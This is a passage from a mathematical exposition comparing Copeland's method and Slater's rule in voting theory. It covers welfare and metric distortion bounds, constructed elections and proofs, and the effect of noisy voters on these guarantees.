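Alipour and Goyal use the same exchange of roles in a model where voters make random errors when they rank the alternatives. They choose the utilities so that all three majorities in the cycle are only slightly above one half. All three margins then round to the same number, so their argument also covers rules that use only rounded margins. The 100-voter election wouldn't work against such a rule unless the rounding was extremely coarse, because a 98 to 2 majority is much larger than a 51 to 49 majority.

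The deduction doesn't apply to lotteries, because it relies on the rule always electing the same alternative. In the three-alternative election with γ = 0.5, when the two large groups are very large, choosing the winner uniformly at random gives an expected welfare of nearly half that of a\*. The ratio is then about 2.1, compared with almost 9 for electing w.

It also does not cover versions of Copeland's method or Slater's rule that break ties by looking at the ballots, because these versions use more than the majority graph. The cycle of three duplicates covers them because w wins outright under both rules, so no tie-break is needed.

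## When the two rules elect different alternatives, which loses less?

Neither rule loses less in general. On one majority graph with six alternatives, Slater's winner can have nine times the welfare of Copeland's. With different voters but the same graph, Copeland's winner can be the best alternative, with three times the welfare of Slater's.

### A graph on which the rules disagree

The six alternatives fall into three blocks, which are x on its own, three y's and two z's. x beats every y, every y beats both z's, and both z's beat x. Inside a block, the alternative with the lower number wins. Three voters are enough to produce this graph:

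- x, y1, y2, y3, z1, z2
- y1, y2, y3, z1, z2, x
- z1, z2, x, y1, y2, y3

| Alternative | Copeland score | Reversals that make it a Condorcet winner | Further reversals among the others | Slater score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| y1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| y2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| y3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| z1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| z2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Copeland's method elects y1, which loses only to x. Slater's rule elects x, because the ranking x, y1, y2, y3, z1, z2 reverses only the two arrows from the z's to x.

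The "further reversals" column can be proved by considering each alternative on top. If x is on top, the other five are already in order, so no further reversals are needed. If y1 is on top, the others still contain the cycle x, y2, z1 and the cycle x, y3, z2. These cycles share no arrow, so at least two reversals are needed, and reversing the two arrows into x is enough. The same argument works for y2 and y3. If one of the z's is on top, the other z still forms a cycle with x and y1. Reversing its arrow to x removes every remaining cycle, so one further reversal is needed. Every ranking without x on top therefore reverses at least three arrows.

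Two of y1's four victories are over the other y's. If the y's formed a cycle among themselves instead, each would have three victories, and x would tie with them for first place under Copeland's method. Slater's rule would elect x either way. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, use the term weak composition-consistency for the requirement that changing the arrows inside such a block should not affect which outside alternatives win, or whether any member of the block wins. Slater's rule satisfies it and Copeland's method does not. This seems to be a point in favour of Slater's rule, since the results among three near-copies are little evidence of whether x is a good choice, but it doesn't make x the better choice for the voters.

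Six is the smallest number of alternatives for which the two rules can disagree regardless of how ties are broken. In a tie-free graph with five alternatives and no Condorcet winner, the highest Copeland score is 2 or 3. If it is 2, all five alternatives tie under Copeland's method. If it is 3, a Copeland winner needs one reversal to become a Condorcet winner and at most one more to put the other four in order, so its Slater score is at most 2. Every alternative with a lower Copeland score needs at least two reversals just to become a Condorcet winner. Some Copeland winner is therefore also a Slater winner. Similar reasoning covers four alternatives, and with three the two rules always give the same result.

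### Three electorates with the same graph

The blocks form a cycle, so they can take the roles of w, the duplicates and a\* in Flanigan and colleagues' construction, again with groups of 49, 49 and 2 voters. Any of the three blocks can have the highest welfare, and that choice determines the roles of the other two.

Every voter has public spirit γ = 0.5, values all members of a block equally, and lists the y's and z's in numerical order. In the table, Y stands for y1, y2, y3 and Z for z1, z2. The last two columns give the welfare ratio with 100 voters and its limit as the two large groups grow.

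| Best, middle and worst block | 49 voters | 49 voters | 2 voters | Copeland's method (elects y1) | Slater's rule (elects x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z, Y, x | Z, x, Y | Y, Z, x | x, Y, Z | 2.9 → 3 | 6.6 → 9 |
| x, Z, Y | x, Y, Z | Z, x, Y | Y, Z, x | 6.6 → 9 | 1 |
| Y, x, Z | Y, Z, x | x, Y, Z | Z, x, Y | 1 | 2.9 → 3 |

The three elections use the same three rankings and have the same majority graph, but they differ in which ranking only two voters submit. In the first row, x beats each y by 51 to 49, each y beats each z by 51 to 49, and each z beats x by 98 to 2. In the second row, x beats each y by 98 to 2, and in the third, each y beats each z by 98 to 2.

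Copeland's method does better in the first and third elections, and Slater's rule does better in the second. In the limit, each rule's three ratios are 1, 3 and 9 in some order, so neither rule would have an advantage if the three elections were equally likely. No other majority-graph rule could do better on average over them, since it would have to elect from the same block each time.

The full ballots do not determine which rule loses less either. In the first election, suppose that the 49 voters who rank the blocks Z, x, Y have a utility of 0.9 for x instead of 1/9. The average utility of x rises from 0.074 to 0.461, while the z's stay at 0.49 and the y's at 0.17. Nobody's ranking changes, and the z's still have a slightly higher average than x. But Slater's ratio falls from 6.6 to about 1.06 while Copeland's stays at 2.9, so Slater's rule now makes a much better choice than Copeland's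 on the same ballots.

#### Can Slater's rule be nine times worse?

In the table, Copeland's method can do nine times worse than Slater's rule but never more than three times better. This asymmetry is specific to this graph and doesn't show that Copeland's method is riskier in general. Here x beats y1, so at least half of the voters prefer x to y1, and the key lemma limits the welfare of y1 to three times that of x.

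A graph with 16 alternatives gives the opposite result. It again has three blocks in a cycle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X.

- X has five members, each of which beats two of the others.
- Y has six members, each of which beats two or three of the others.
- Z has five members in a strict order, so the first beats the other four.

Each member of X has 6 + 2 = 8 victories, and a member of Y has at most 5 + 3 = 8. The first member of Z has 5 + 4 = 9, so Copeland's method elects it.

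Slater's rule elects from X. Ranking the blocks in the order X, Y, Z reverses the 25 arrows from Z to X, plus a fixed number of arrows inside X and Y that no ranking can avoid reversing. A ranking with a member of Z on top reverses at least 26 arrows plus that fixed number, and one with a member of Y on top reverses at least 30 plus that number. As before, counting cycles that share no arrows proves these minimums.

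If Z is now the best block, Y the middle one and X the worst, Copeland's method elects a best alternative, and the ratio for Slater's rule approaches 9. Either rule can therefore do nine times worse than the other when γ = 0.5, which is the largest gap the squared bound allows.

### How far apart the two winners can be

Airiau (2009), in *Introduction to Tournaments*, lists Copeland's method and Slater's rule among the pairs of rules that can have no winner in common. The six-alternative graph is one example, and a larger version shows how different the winners can be.

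If the y block has q members and the z block q − 1, and the rest of the graph follows the same pattern, then x has q victories and y1 has 2q − 2, losing only to x. Slater's rule elects x because putting x on top takes q − 1 reversals, while putting y1 on top takes q. With q = 51 there are 102 alternatives. y1 beats 100 of its 101 rivals and x beats 51, but Slater's rule elects x, by 50 reversals to 51. Another 48 y's have more victories than x, so Slater's winner ranks fiftieth by Copeland score.

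Slater's choice looks strange if one expects an alternative that is nearly a Condorcet winner, which Klamler points out is what the Copeland ranking selects. Slater's rule selects x in this example because removing x leaves no cycles, whereas removing y1 leaves almost as much disorder as before.

Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1995), in *The Copeland measure of Condorcet choice functions*, proposed a way to compare any such rule with Copeland's method. For each graph, they divide the highest Copeland score among the rule's winners by the highest score of any alternative, then find how low this ratio can go. Airiau gives the value for Slater's rule as 1/2. It can't be lower, since a Slater winner beats at least half of its rivals. In the family above, the ratio is q/(2q − 2), which approaches 1/2 as q grows.

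A Copeland winner with few defeats, however, can't be far down a Slater ranking. Suppose an alternative has k others above it in a Slater ranking. If it beat more than half of them, moving it to the top would remove more reversals than it added, so the ranking would not be optimal. It must therefore lose to at least half of the k, so an alternative with d defeats has at most 2d others above it. In the 102-alternative graph, y1 has one defeat, so it must be in the top three, and it is second. The guarantee is weak when cycles are so common that even the Copeland winner loses many contests.

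#### Whole rankings

The two rules' complete rankings can differ even more than their winners. When the graph has no ties and the number of alternatives m is odd, the rules can put all m(m − 1)/2 pairs in opposite orders (Charon and Hudry, 2011, *Maximum Distance Between Slater Orders and Copeland Orders of Tournaments*).

This extreme case is less dramatic than it sounds, because when m is odd, there are graphs in which every alternative has the same number of victories. Any ranking of such a graph is a Copeland ranking, including the reverse of a Slater ranking.

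Even when a graph has only one Slater ranking, ordering the alternatives by victories can contradict most of it. Charon and Hudry show that, for odd m, the two rankings can disagree on as many as (m − 2)(m − 3)/2 pairs, which is 36 of 55 pairs with 11 alternatives and 4,851 of 5,050 with 101.

#### How often do the winners differ?

These are worst cases, and there seems to be little evidence on how often the two rules elect different alternatives. The nearest data are in *Maps of Tournaments* (Nikolow, Faliszewski and Szufa, 2026), which applies both rules to 368 graphs with 12 players each. Results from NBA basketball and Polish bridge leagues supplied 148 of the graphs, and the rest were artificial. Copeland's method had a single winner in 224 graphs and Slater's rule in 236, and each rule had a single winner in some graphs where the other had a tie.

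The counts imply that the two rules' sets of winners differed in at least 14 of the graphs, but in many of these, one rule may only have broken a tie that the other left. The counts don't give the share of graphs in which the rules had no winner in common.

The figure for real elections could also be quite different. Only 46 of the 368 graphs had a Condorcet winner, so the two rules could elect different alternatives in most of them. Nikolow and colleagues also examined majority graphs from simulated elections with 8 candidates and 96 voters, and most of these were close to a plain ranking. The rules probably disagree less often in such elections.

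### Ordering by victories is within a factor of five

The two rules' rankings are always fairly close in how many arrows they reverse. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra (2006), in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, proved that a Copeland ranking reverses at most five times as many arrows as a Slater ranking, however one breaks ties between equal scores. In the six-alternative graph, a Copeland ranking reverses between three and five arrows, depending on the tie-break, and a Slater ranking reverses two.

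The proof compares an alternative's position with its number of defeats. In a graph without cycles, an alternative with three defeats belongs in fourth place. A ranking's misplacement is the sum, over all alternatives, of the absolute difference between the number of alternatives ranked above each one and the number that beat it. Let C be the number of arrows that the Copeland ranking reverses and S the number that the Slater ranking reverses. The argument has four steps.

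1. If an alternative has five others above it but only three defeats, at least two of the arrows between it and the others are reversed. Each reversed arrow involves two alternatives, so the misplacement of any ranking is at most twice its number of reversals. For the Slater ranking, it is at most 2S.
2. Sorting by defeats gives the smallest possible misplacement. A Copeland ranking does exactly this, so its misplacement is also at most 2S.
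3. Going from the Slater ranking to the Copeland ranking, add up how many places each alternative moves. The total is at most the sum of the two misplacements, or 4S.
4. The number of pairs that two rankings order differently is never more than this total. Each such pair adds at most one reversal, so C − S ≤ 4S, which gives C ≤ 5S.

The factor of five can't be improved. Coppersmith and colleagues start from a plain ranking, divide it into consecutive blocks of 2t + 1 alternatives, and let some members of each block's lower half beat members of the upper half one or two blocks above. These upsets take victories from the top members of each block and give extra ones to the bottom members, so that ordering by victories almost reverses the original order inside most blocks. The original ranking reverses only the upsets, about t²/2 per block. The Copeland ranking reverses the upsets and nearly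 all of the roughly 2t² arrows inside each block, about 5t²/2 per block in total.

In the construction, the alternative with the most victories is the middle member of the first block. The original ranking, which has nearly the fewest possible reversals, ranks t alternatives above that alternative.

The theorem makes Copeland's method a reasonable quick substitute for Slater's rule when the aim is a ranking with few reversals. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's (2006) approximation scheme gets closer to the minimum number of reversals.

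### Why few reversals do not protect welfare

A factor of five in reversals does not imply any particular factor in welfare. Even two rankings with the same number of reversals can have top alternatives with very different welfare. When a\*, d and w form a three-way cycle, each tops a Slater ranking, and with γ = 0.5 their welfare can be close to the ratio 9:3:1.

The larger versions of the six-alternative graph show the same thing without ties. With q = 101, the Slater ranking has x on top and reverses 100 arrows. Swapping x and y1 gives a ranking with 101 reversals, 1% more. If x is the best block and Y the worst, this swap cuts the winner's welfare to about a ninth. If Y is the best block, the swap roughly triples the winner's welfare. A method that only guarantees a ranking within 1% of the minimum number of reversals could return either ranking.

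One reason is that the number of reversals depends on the whole ranking, while welfare depends only on the top alternative. With hundreds of alternatives, most arrows are between losers. The swap also adds only one reversal, of the arrow from x to y1, whether voters are nearly indifferent between the two or much better off with x.

Rankings with very different numbers of reversals can also elect the same alternative. If one of the graphs on which the factor is close to five gains an alternative that beats all the others, that alternative goes first in both rankings without any reversals. The factor stays the same, but both rules now elect the new alternative and lose the same amount of welfare.

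## How much can they lose when preferences reflect distances?

If voters rank alternatives by distance, their average distance to the winner under Copeland's method or Slater's rule is at most five times their average distance to the best alternative. This bound holds even if voters aren't public-spirited, and it doesn't get worse as the number of alternatives grows.

*Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, 2015) proposed a model in which voters and alternatives are points in a common space. A voter's distance to the winner measures how bad the outcome is for that voter. Each voter ranks nearer alternatives above more distant ones and may rank equally distant ones in either order. The space can be a political spectrum, a road network or something more abstract, as long as it obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through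 a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

The social cost of an alternative is the sum of all voters' distances to it. In this section a\* is the alternative with the lowest social cost. The metric distortion of a rule is the largest value that

$$\frac{\text{social cost of } w}{\text{social cost of } a^*}$$

can take, over all rankings and all distances that fit them.

### A majority win costs at most a factor of three

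Suppose a share s of the voters prefer w to a\*, and let D be the distance between w and a\*. Each of these voters is at least as close to w as to a\*, and by the triangle inequality the voter's distances to w and a\* add up to at least D. Each is therefore at least D/2 from a\*, so the average distance to a\* over all voters is at least sD/2.

Electing w instead of a\* costs these voters nothing extra, and it costs each of the others at most D more. This adds at most (1 − s)D to the average, so

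$$\frac{\text{social cost of } w}{\text{social cost of } a^*}\le 1+\frac{(1-s)D}{sD/2}=\frac{2}{s}-1.$$

If at least half of the voters prefer w to a\*, the ratio is at most 3.

This does the same job as the key lemma for public-spirited voters, but it also holds for selfish ones.

The total distance from voters to a Condorcet winner is therefore never more than three times the smallest total for any alternative. In the four-alternative election where everybody ranked c second, two thirds of voters prefer c to each rival, so if their rankings reflect distances, the total distance to c is at most 2/(2/3) − 1 = 2 times the smallest total.

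Plurality's guarantee is much weaker in this model. With m alternatives, the plurality winner may be the first choice of only 1/m of the voters, and the formula then gives 2m − 1. Anshelevich and colleagues show that plurality and Borda can both reach this figure, which is 19 with ten alternatives. The order of the rules is therefore the reverse of their order with unit-sum utilities.

No deterministic rule has a distortion below 3. Suppose alternatives A and B are 2 apart, half of the voters are at A, and the other half are midway between the two and vote for B. If the rule elects B, the voters' average distance from the winner is 1.5, three times the 0.5 it would be with A. If the rule elects A, the same example with the names swapped gives the same ratio. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) concludes from the two results that any rule can be changed to elect the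 Condorcet winner whenever there is one without increasing its distortion.

### Why two steps give five and not nine

Without a Condorcet winner, a majority may prefer a\* to w. Both rules elect uncovered alternatives, so in that case a majority prefers w to some z, and a majority prefers z to a\*. Applying the factor of 3 twice gives a bound of 9, the same as for public spirit of 0.5. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) uses this general method of squaring the pairwise factor. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the correct bound with distances is 5.

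Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules*, set out a more general version of the proof, which becomes quite short for simple majorities. Let D again be the distance between w and a\*, let e be the distance between z and a\*, and suppose first that e is at most D. A voter's ranking then implies a minimum distance from a\*:

| The voter prefers | Minimum distance from a\* |
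|---|---|
| w to z, but not z to a\* | (D − e)/2 |
| z to a\*, but not w to z | e/2 |
| w to z and z to a\* | D/2 |

The last two rows follow from the argument about a direct majority win. For the first of these rows, a voter who prefers w to z is no further from w than from z, and z is at most e further away than a\*. The voter is therefore at most e further from w than from a\*. The voter's distances to w and a\* add up to at least D, so the distance to a\* is at least (D − e)/2.

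The third minimum is the sum of the other two. We can therefore count (D − e)/2 for every voter who prefers w to z and e/2 for every voter who prefers z to a\*. Each group contains at least half of the electorate, so the average distance to a\* is at least

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{D-e}{2}+\frac12\cdot\frac{e}{2}=\frac{D}{4}.$$

If e is larger than D, the voters who prefer z to a\* are all more than D/2 from a\*, and they make up at least half of the electorate. In both cases, electing w instead of a\* adds at most D to anyone's distance. D is at most four times the average distance to a\*, so the total distance is at most five times the optimum.

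The average distance to a\* is at least D/4 whether w beats a\* directly or in two steps. A direct win also guarantees that half of the voters lose nothing when w wins. Without that guarantee, the maximum extra distance rises from twice the optimum to four times.

Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala (2017), in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules*, have another proof, which shows that the losses add up instead of multiplying. Assign every voter v a partner v′, using each voter as a partner exactly once, so that at least one of v and v′ prefers w to z. This is possible because at least half of the voters do. Then

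$$d(v,w)\le d(v,a^*)+d(v',a^*)+d(v',z).$$

The right-hand side is the length of a route from v to z through a\* and v′, so it is at least the distance from v to z. If v prefers w to z, w is no further from v than z is, and the inequality holds. If v′ prefers w to z, ending the route at w instead of z makes it no longer, so the inequality holds in this case too. Summing over all voters, the social cost of w is at most that of z plus twice that of a\*. The social cost of z is at most three times that of a\*, so the social cost of w is at most five times that of a\*.

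If the voters' total distance to z is three times their total distance to a\*, the inequality limits their total distance to w to 5/3 of that to z. A ratio of 9 would require the total for w to be three times the total for z as well. The model of public spirit has no comparable constraint connecting different voters' utilities, so losses can multiply there.

### An election that reaches five

Suppose 100 people vote on where to build a clinic, and the possible sites are a\*, w and z. A junction has a 1 km road to each site. A village has 1 km roads to a\* and z, but no road to w. Of the voters, 49 live at a\*, 49 in the village and 2 at the junction.

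| Voters | Ranking | Distance to a\* | Distance to z | Distance to w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 at a\* | a\*, w, z | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 49 in the village | z, a\*, w | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 at the junction | w, z, a\* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Social cost | | 51 | 149 | 247 |

Several voters are equally far from two sites, and the table shows how they rank those sites. Tiny changes to the road lengths would make these voters strictly prefer the site they rank higher in the table.

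These ballots are the same as in the earlier 100-voter election, except that z replaces the duplicates, so the majorities are the same. Electing w gives a ratio of 247/51, or about 4.8. As the two large groups grow, the average distances approach 2.5 for w and 0.5 for a\*, so the ratio approaches 5.

With only three sites, w wins only if the tie-break favours it. As before, replacing z with three neighbouring sites that form a cycle makes w win outright under both rules. The upper bound of 5 applies to Slater's rule because its winner is uncovered, so both rules have a metric distortion of exactly 5.

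The same distances also work for the six-alternative graph on which the two rules disagree. Over the three electorates described for that graph, each rule's ratios approach 1, 3 and 5 in some order. With public-spirited voters, the ratios were 1, 3 and 9.

### What the majority graph can guarantee

The earlier argument, which exchanges roles in a three-way cycle, also works with distances. Goel and colleagues point out that every deterministic majority-graph rule therefore has a distortion of at least 5, so none has a better worst case than Copeland's method and Slater's rule. Munagala and Wang first showed that rules that also use the margins can have a distortion below 5.

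Frank and Lederer (2024), in *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions*, prove a bound for each majority graph separately. If the elected alternative can reach every other by following at most k arrows, and needs k for at least one, its social cost is at most 1 + 2k times the optimum. Electorates with the same majority graph can come arbitrarily close to that ratio.

In a tie-free graph, the guarantee is therefore 3 for a Condorcet winner, 5 for any other uncovered alternative, and 7 or more for a covered one. In the four-alternative graph used earlier, it is 5 for w, d1 and a\*, and 7 for d2. So Copeland's and Slater's winners have the same guarantee on every tie-free graph, even when the rules elect different alternatives. If we know only the majority graph, metric distortion gives no reason to prefer either rule.

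#### Choosing by lottery

A lottery can do better on average. Frank and Lederer study C1 maximal lotteries, which use only the majority graph to give each alternative a probability of winning. These probabilities make the drawn alternative at least as likely to beat any given alternative as to lose to it. A Condorcet winner gets probability 1.

Every alternative that can win this lottery reaches a\* in at most two steps, and the chance of drawing one that loses to a\* is at most one half. The average number of steps to a\* is therefore at most 1.5, so the expected cost is at most 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4 times the optimum.

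In the three-way cycle, each alternative wins with probability 1/3, and the average number of steps is 1, which gives a factor of 3. For the clinic, the expected social cost is 149, about 2.9 times the optimum. For an odd number m of alternatives, Frank and Lederer construct a graph on which no lottery guarantees a factor below 4 − 3/m, so 4 is the best possible factor when m is unlimited. However, the bound applies to the average over many draws, and a single draw can select an alternative whose social cost is five times the optimum.

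### The median voter and the worst-off voters

Total distance doesn't show how distances vary between people, so Anshelevich and colleagues also compare the median distance to w with the median distance to a\*, where a\* is now the alternative with the lowest median distance. The bound is again 5 for any uncovered alternative.

This follows from the minimum distances in the earlier proof. At least half the voters are (D − e)/2 or more from a\*, and at least half are e/2 or more from it. The larger of these two distances is at least D/4, so the median distance to a\* is also at least D/4. (When there are two middle voters, the median here is the larger of their distances.) Electing w instead of a\* adds at most D to each voter's distance, so it adds at most D to the median.

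For the median, no deterministic rule can improve on 5, even if it uses the complete rankings. Here is an election with three voters that shows why:

| Voter | Ranking | Distance to a\* | Distance to z | Distance to w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w, z, a\* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | z, a\*, w | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | a\*, w, z | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Median | | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The three rankings treat the alternatives symmetrically, so whichever one the rule elects can be assigned the distances of w. Copeland's method and Slater's rule are therefore both optimal for the median. Plurality and Borda have no finite guarantee for the median when there are three or more alternatives. A lottery can again do better on average, and *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich and Postl, 2015) constructs one over the uncovered set with a median distortion of 4.

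Anshelevich and colleagues extend the bound of 5 for Copeland's method to higher percentiles, such as the distance that three quarters of voters don't exceed. For percentiles below the median, every deterministic rule can have an unlimited ratio. In the clinic example, the nearest quarter of voters are at distance 0 from a\* and at least 1 from w.

Goel and colleagues look at the voters who bear the highest costs. For each number k, they add up the k largest distances to w and divide the total by the sum of the k largest distances to another alternative. The fairness ratio is the largest such ratio over all k and all other alternatives. When k = 1, the ratio compares only the worst-off voter under each alternative, and when k equals the number of voters, it is the ordinary ratio of social costs.

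The fairness ratio of an uncovered alternative is also at most 5, by almost the same proof with partners. Any k voters have k different partners, so the sum of the partners' distances to a\* or z can't exceed the sum of the k largest distances to that alternative. In the clinic example, the worst-off voters travel 3 km to w and would have travelled 1 km to a\*, a ratio of 3.

One winner meets the bound for every k at once, even though a rule designed to minimise total distance might have treated a small group very badly. The result also covers other ways of giving more weight to large costs, such as the square root of the sum of squared distances. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, report that a rule based on full rankings achieves the optimal fairness ratio, which is 3 rather than 5.

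### When do preferences behave like distances?

Anshelevich and colleagues prove that every set of rankings fits some distances, so ballots can't refute the distance assumption. For example, we can choose every voter's distances to the alternatives between 1 and 3, increasing from the voter's first choice to their last. Goel and colleagues show that distances between voters and alternatives are consistent if none is longer than a detour through another alternative and another voter. Such a detour has three parts, each of length at least 1, so it is at least as long as any direct distance, which is at most 3.

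The assumption instead limits how much more strongly some voters can feel than others. In the Cambridge housing example, suppose that rejecting the proposal costs each renter 100 and accepting it costs them nothing. The two options are then at least 100 apart, so a homeowner's distances to them must add up to at least 100. A homeowner who prefers rejection is therefore at least 50 from acceptance, which rules out the original example, where acceptance cost homeowners only 1. When 90% of voters prefer rejection, the ratio is at most about 1.2 under the distance assumption, compared with 11 in the original example.

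So the model excludes cases where a nearly unaffected majority outvotes a minority with a great deal at stake. These cases are one of the main reasons to worry about majority voting, and we can conclude little about them from the bound of 5.

The assumption is most natural for choosing the location of a public facility, because people actually travel to it. But someone who visits a clinic every week is affected more by its location than a neighbour who never goes, and distance alone doesn't capture this. In politics, the distance might be the number of issues on which a voter and a candidate disagree, or the gap between them on a left-right spectrum. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that such spatial models can't perfectly capture most real situations, but cite evidence that these models can be more accurate than other models of preferences.

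A ratio of distances also can't be compared directly with a ratio of utilities. If a voter's utility for a clinic is 10 minus the distance to it, the average utilities in the limiting case are 9.5 for a\* and 7.5 for w, a welfare ratio of less than 1.3. So the ratios of 5 for distances and 9 for public-spirited voters don't show that either rule does better in one kind of election than in the other.

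The worst cases also depend on voters who are nearly indifferent between their favourite and another alternative, like the villagers in the clinic example. Anshelevich and Postl study more decisive voters, who are much closer to their first choice than to their second. In the extreme case, every voter is exactly at an alternative, as when a committee elects one of its own members. Electing a randomly chosen voter's favourite then has a distortion of about 2 instead of about 3. Condorcet-consistent rules benefit less when there are many alternatives. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* shows that, even in this extreme case, every deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule has a distortion of at least 3 − 12/(m + 2) with m alternatives, which is 2 for ten alternatives and about 2.9 for a hundred.

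## How much do they lose when votes are noisy or elections are typical?

Copeland's method and Slater's rule can lose only a limited amount of welfare if voters err at random and do so most often when they hardly care. In a large electorate whose utilities lie between 0 and 1, the welfare ratio is at most about β, a measure of how accurately people vote. Average losses are probably much smaller, although the simulations described below don't test either rule directly.

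### Noisy votes reveal how much people care

Alipour and Goyal use the Plackett–Luce model, in which a voter fills in a ranking from the top. At each place, the voter picks one of the remaining alternatives, with probabilities proportional to e^(βu), where u is the voter's utility for the alternative. It follows that the voter ranks a above b with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(a)-u(b))}}.$$

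This is a logistic function of β times the utility gap. The same rankings result if voters misjudge each utility by a random amount, with a typical error proportional to 1/β, and then rank the alternatives by these estimates. Social welfare is still the sum of the true utilities.

| β | Chance of ranking the better one higher, gap of 0.1 | The same, gap of 1 | Largest ratio if a majority prefers w to a\* | Largest ratio in general |
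|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 60% | 98% | 2.07 | 4.15 |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% | 10.0 | 20.0 |

The Cambridge housing example shows why errors can help. Dividing its utilities by 100 gives each renter a utility of 1 if the proposal is accepted and each homeowner 0.01 if it is rejected. With β = 4, about 98% of renters vote to accept, as do 49% of homeowners, who have so little at stake that they vote almost at random. The proposal passes with about 54% of the vote, whereas without noise 90% would reject it. Rejection wins only if β is above about 22.

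The same thing happens in the four-alternative election where everybody ranked c second and valued it at 0.01. With β = 4 and many voters, c loses to each rival by about 65 to 35. It remains the Condorcet winner only if β exceeds about 110. A group with little at stake splits almost evenly and hardly affects the result, so the size of a majority now carries some information about intensity. Even a rule that ignores margins benefits, because the noise changes who wins the pairwise contests.

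### The bound for two steps

Let W, Z and A be the average utilities of w, z and a\*, and let k be the amount by which the logistic probability exceeds one half when the gap is 1. If w gave a voter nothing, the voter would rank it above a\* with probability at most ½ − k·u(a\*). Each unit of utility from w raises that probability by at most β/4, the steepest slope of the logistic curve. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, average this inequality over voters. If at least half of them prefer w to a\*, then

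$$\frac12\le\frac12+\frac{\beta}{4}W-kA,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{A}{W}\le K=\frac{\beta}{4k}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This is the bound for a direct majority win, and therefore for any Condorcet winner.

If instead w beats z and z beats a\*, applying the bound twice gives K². Alipour and Goyal improve this to 2K by comparing both w and a\* with an imaginary alternative that every voter values at zero. Let q be the share of voters who would rank this alternative above z.

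1. At least half of the voters rank w above z, and w can exceed the imaginary alternative's share by at most βW/4. So ½ ≤ q + βW/4.
2. At most half rank a\* above z, and a\* exceeds the imaginary alternative's share by at least k(A − Z). So q + k(A − Z) ≤ ½.
3. Together these give A − Z ≤ KW. Since w beats z directly, Z ≤ KW as well, and so A ≤ 2KW.

The losses from the two steps add up, as they did with distances. (When β is below about 3.8, K² is smaller than 2K, so simple multiplication gives the better bound. At β = 1 it is 1.17 instead of 2.16.)

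Alipour and Goyal state this theorem for Copeland's method. The proof uses only the fact that w reaches a\* in at most two steps, so it should also cover Slater's rule, though they don't state that result. The bound doesn't depend on the number of alternatives. It also applies when each voter's utilities sum to 1, an assumption under which neither rule has any guarantee without noise.

### A cycle that nearly reaches the bound

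Alipour and Goyal also show that Copeland's distortion comes arbitrarily close to β, in proportion, as β grows. Here is an election of the kind they use, with β = 20:

| Share of voters | Utility for a\* | Utility for z | Utility for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 15% | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 69% | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.278 | 0.16 | 0.017 |

Most voters get almost nothing from any of the three alternatives. They rank w above z about 60% of the time, which is just enough for w to beat z by 50.3 to 49.7. In the same way, z beats a\* by 50.2 to 49.8, while a\* beats w by 59 to 41. If the tie-break picks w, the ratio is about 16.5, compared with an upper bound of 20. As before, replacing z with a cycle of three near-copies makes w win outright under both rules.

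Two of the majorities are so narrow that only several hundred thousand voters would reliably produce them. An ordinary election is therefore unlikely to look like this, even if β is 20.

By the same exchange of roles as before, no deterministic majority-graph rule has a distortion much below β when β is large, so Copeland's method and Slater's rule are close to the best such rules.

For deterministic rules that use rounded margins, Alipour and Goyal prove a weaker bound of nearly 5β/8 when β is large. The figure is lower because all three majorities must now be equally narrow. If each exceeds one half by a small amount g, the two groups that value a\* make up about 6g and 4g of the electorate, and everyone else values w at about 16g/β. Dividing 10g by 16g/β gives 5β/8. It is an open question whether a deterministic rule with exact margins can do better.

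### Lotteries and other rules under noise

Gölz and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries have a distortion of exactly K. These lotteries use the margins to choose probabilities so that the drawn alternative gets, on average, at least half of the votes against any fixed alternative. The inequality for a direct majority win therefore holds on average against a\*, and no second step adds to the loss. With β = 4, this guarantees a ratio of 2.07 instead of 4.15.

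Much of the gain comes from the lottery rather than the margins. In Frank and Lederer's majority-graph lotteries, the probability that the winner needs a second step to reach a\* is at most ½. Expected welfare is then at least ½ × A/K + ½ × A/(2K), so the ratio is at most 4K/3, or about 2.8 when β = 4.

Gölz and colleagues also show that if a rule elects a Condorcet loser (an alternative that loses to every other) with probability at most 1/m, it cannot guarantee less than K for large numbers of alternatives. In their example, a small minority values one alternative at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else slightly prefers each of the others to it. With the right group sizes, every pairwise vote is almost evenly split, so no one can tell from the votes which alternative is worth most.

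Noise reverses the comparison with plurality. At β = 4 with 100 alternatives, plurality's ratio can be about 26. This happens when just under 4% of voters want only w, and the rest value the other 99 alternatives equally and w at zero. The 99 split the vote, so w wins with little more than 1% of first places, despite losing every pairwise vote heavily. Pruned Plurality Veto, which has a near-optimal guarantee for unit-sum utilities without noise, also gets worse as alternatives are added. Borda has the same upper bound as Copeland's method.

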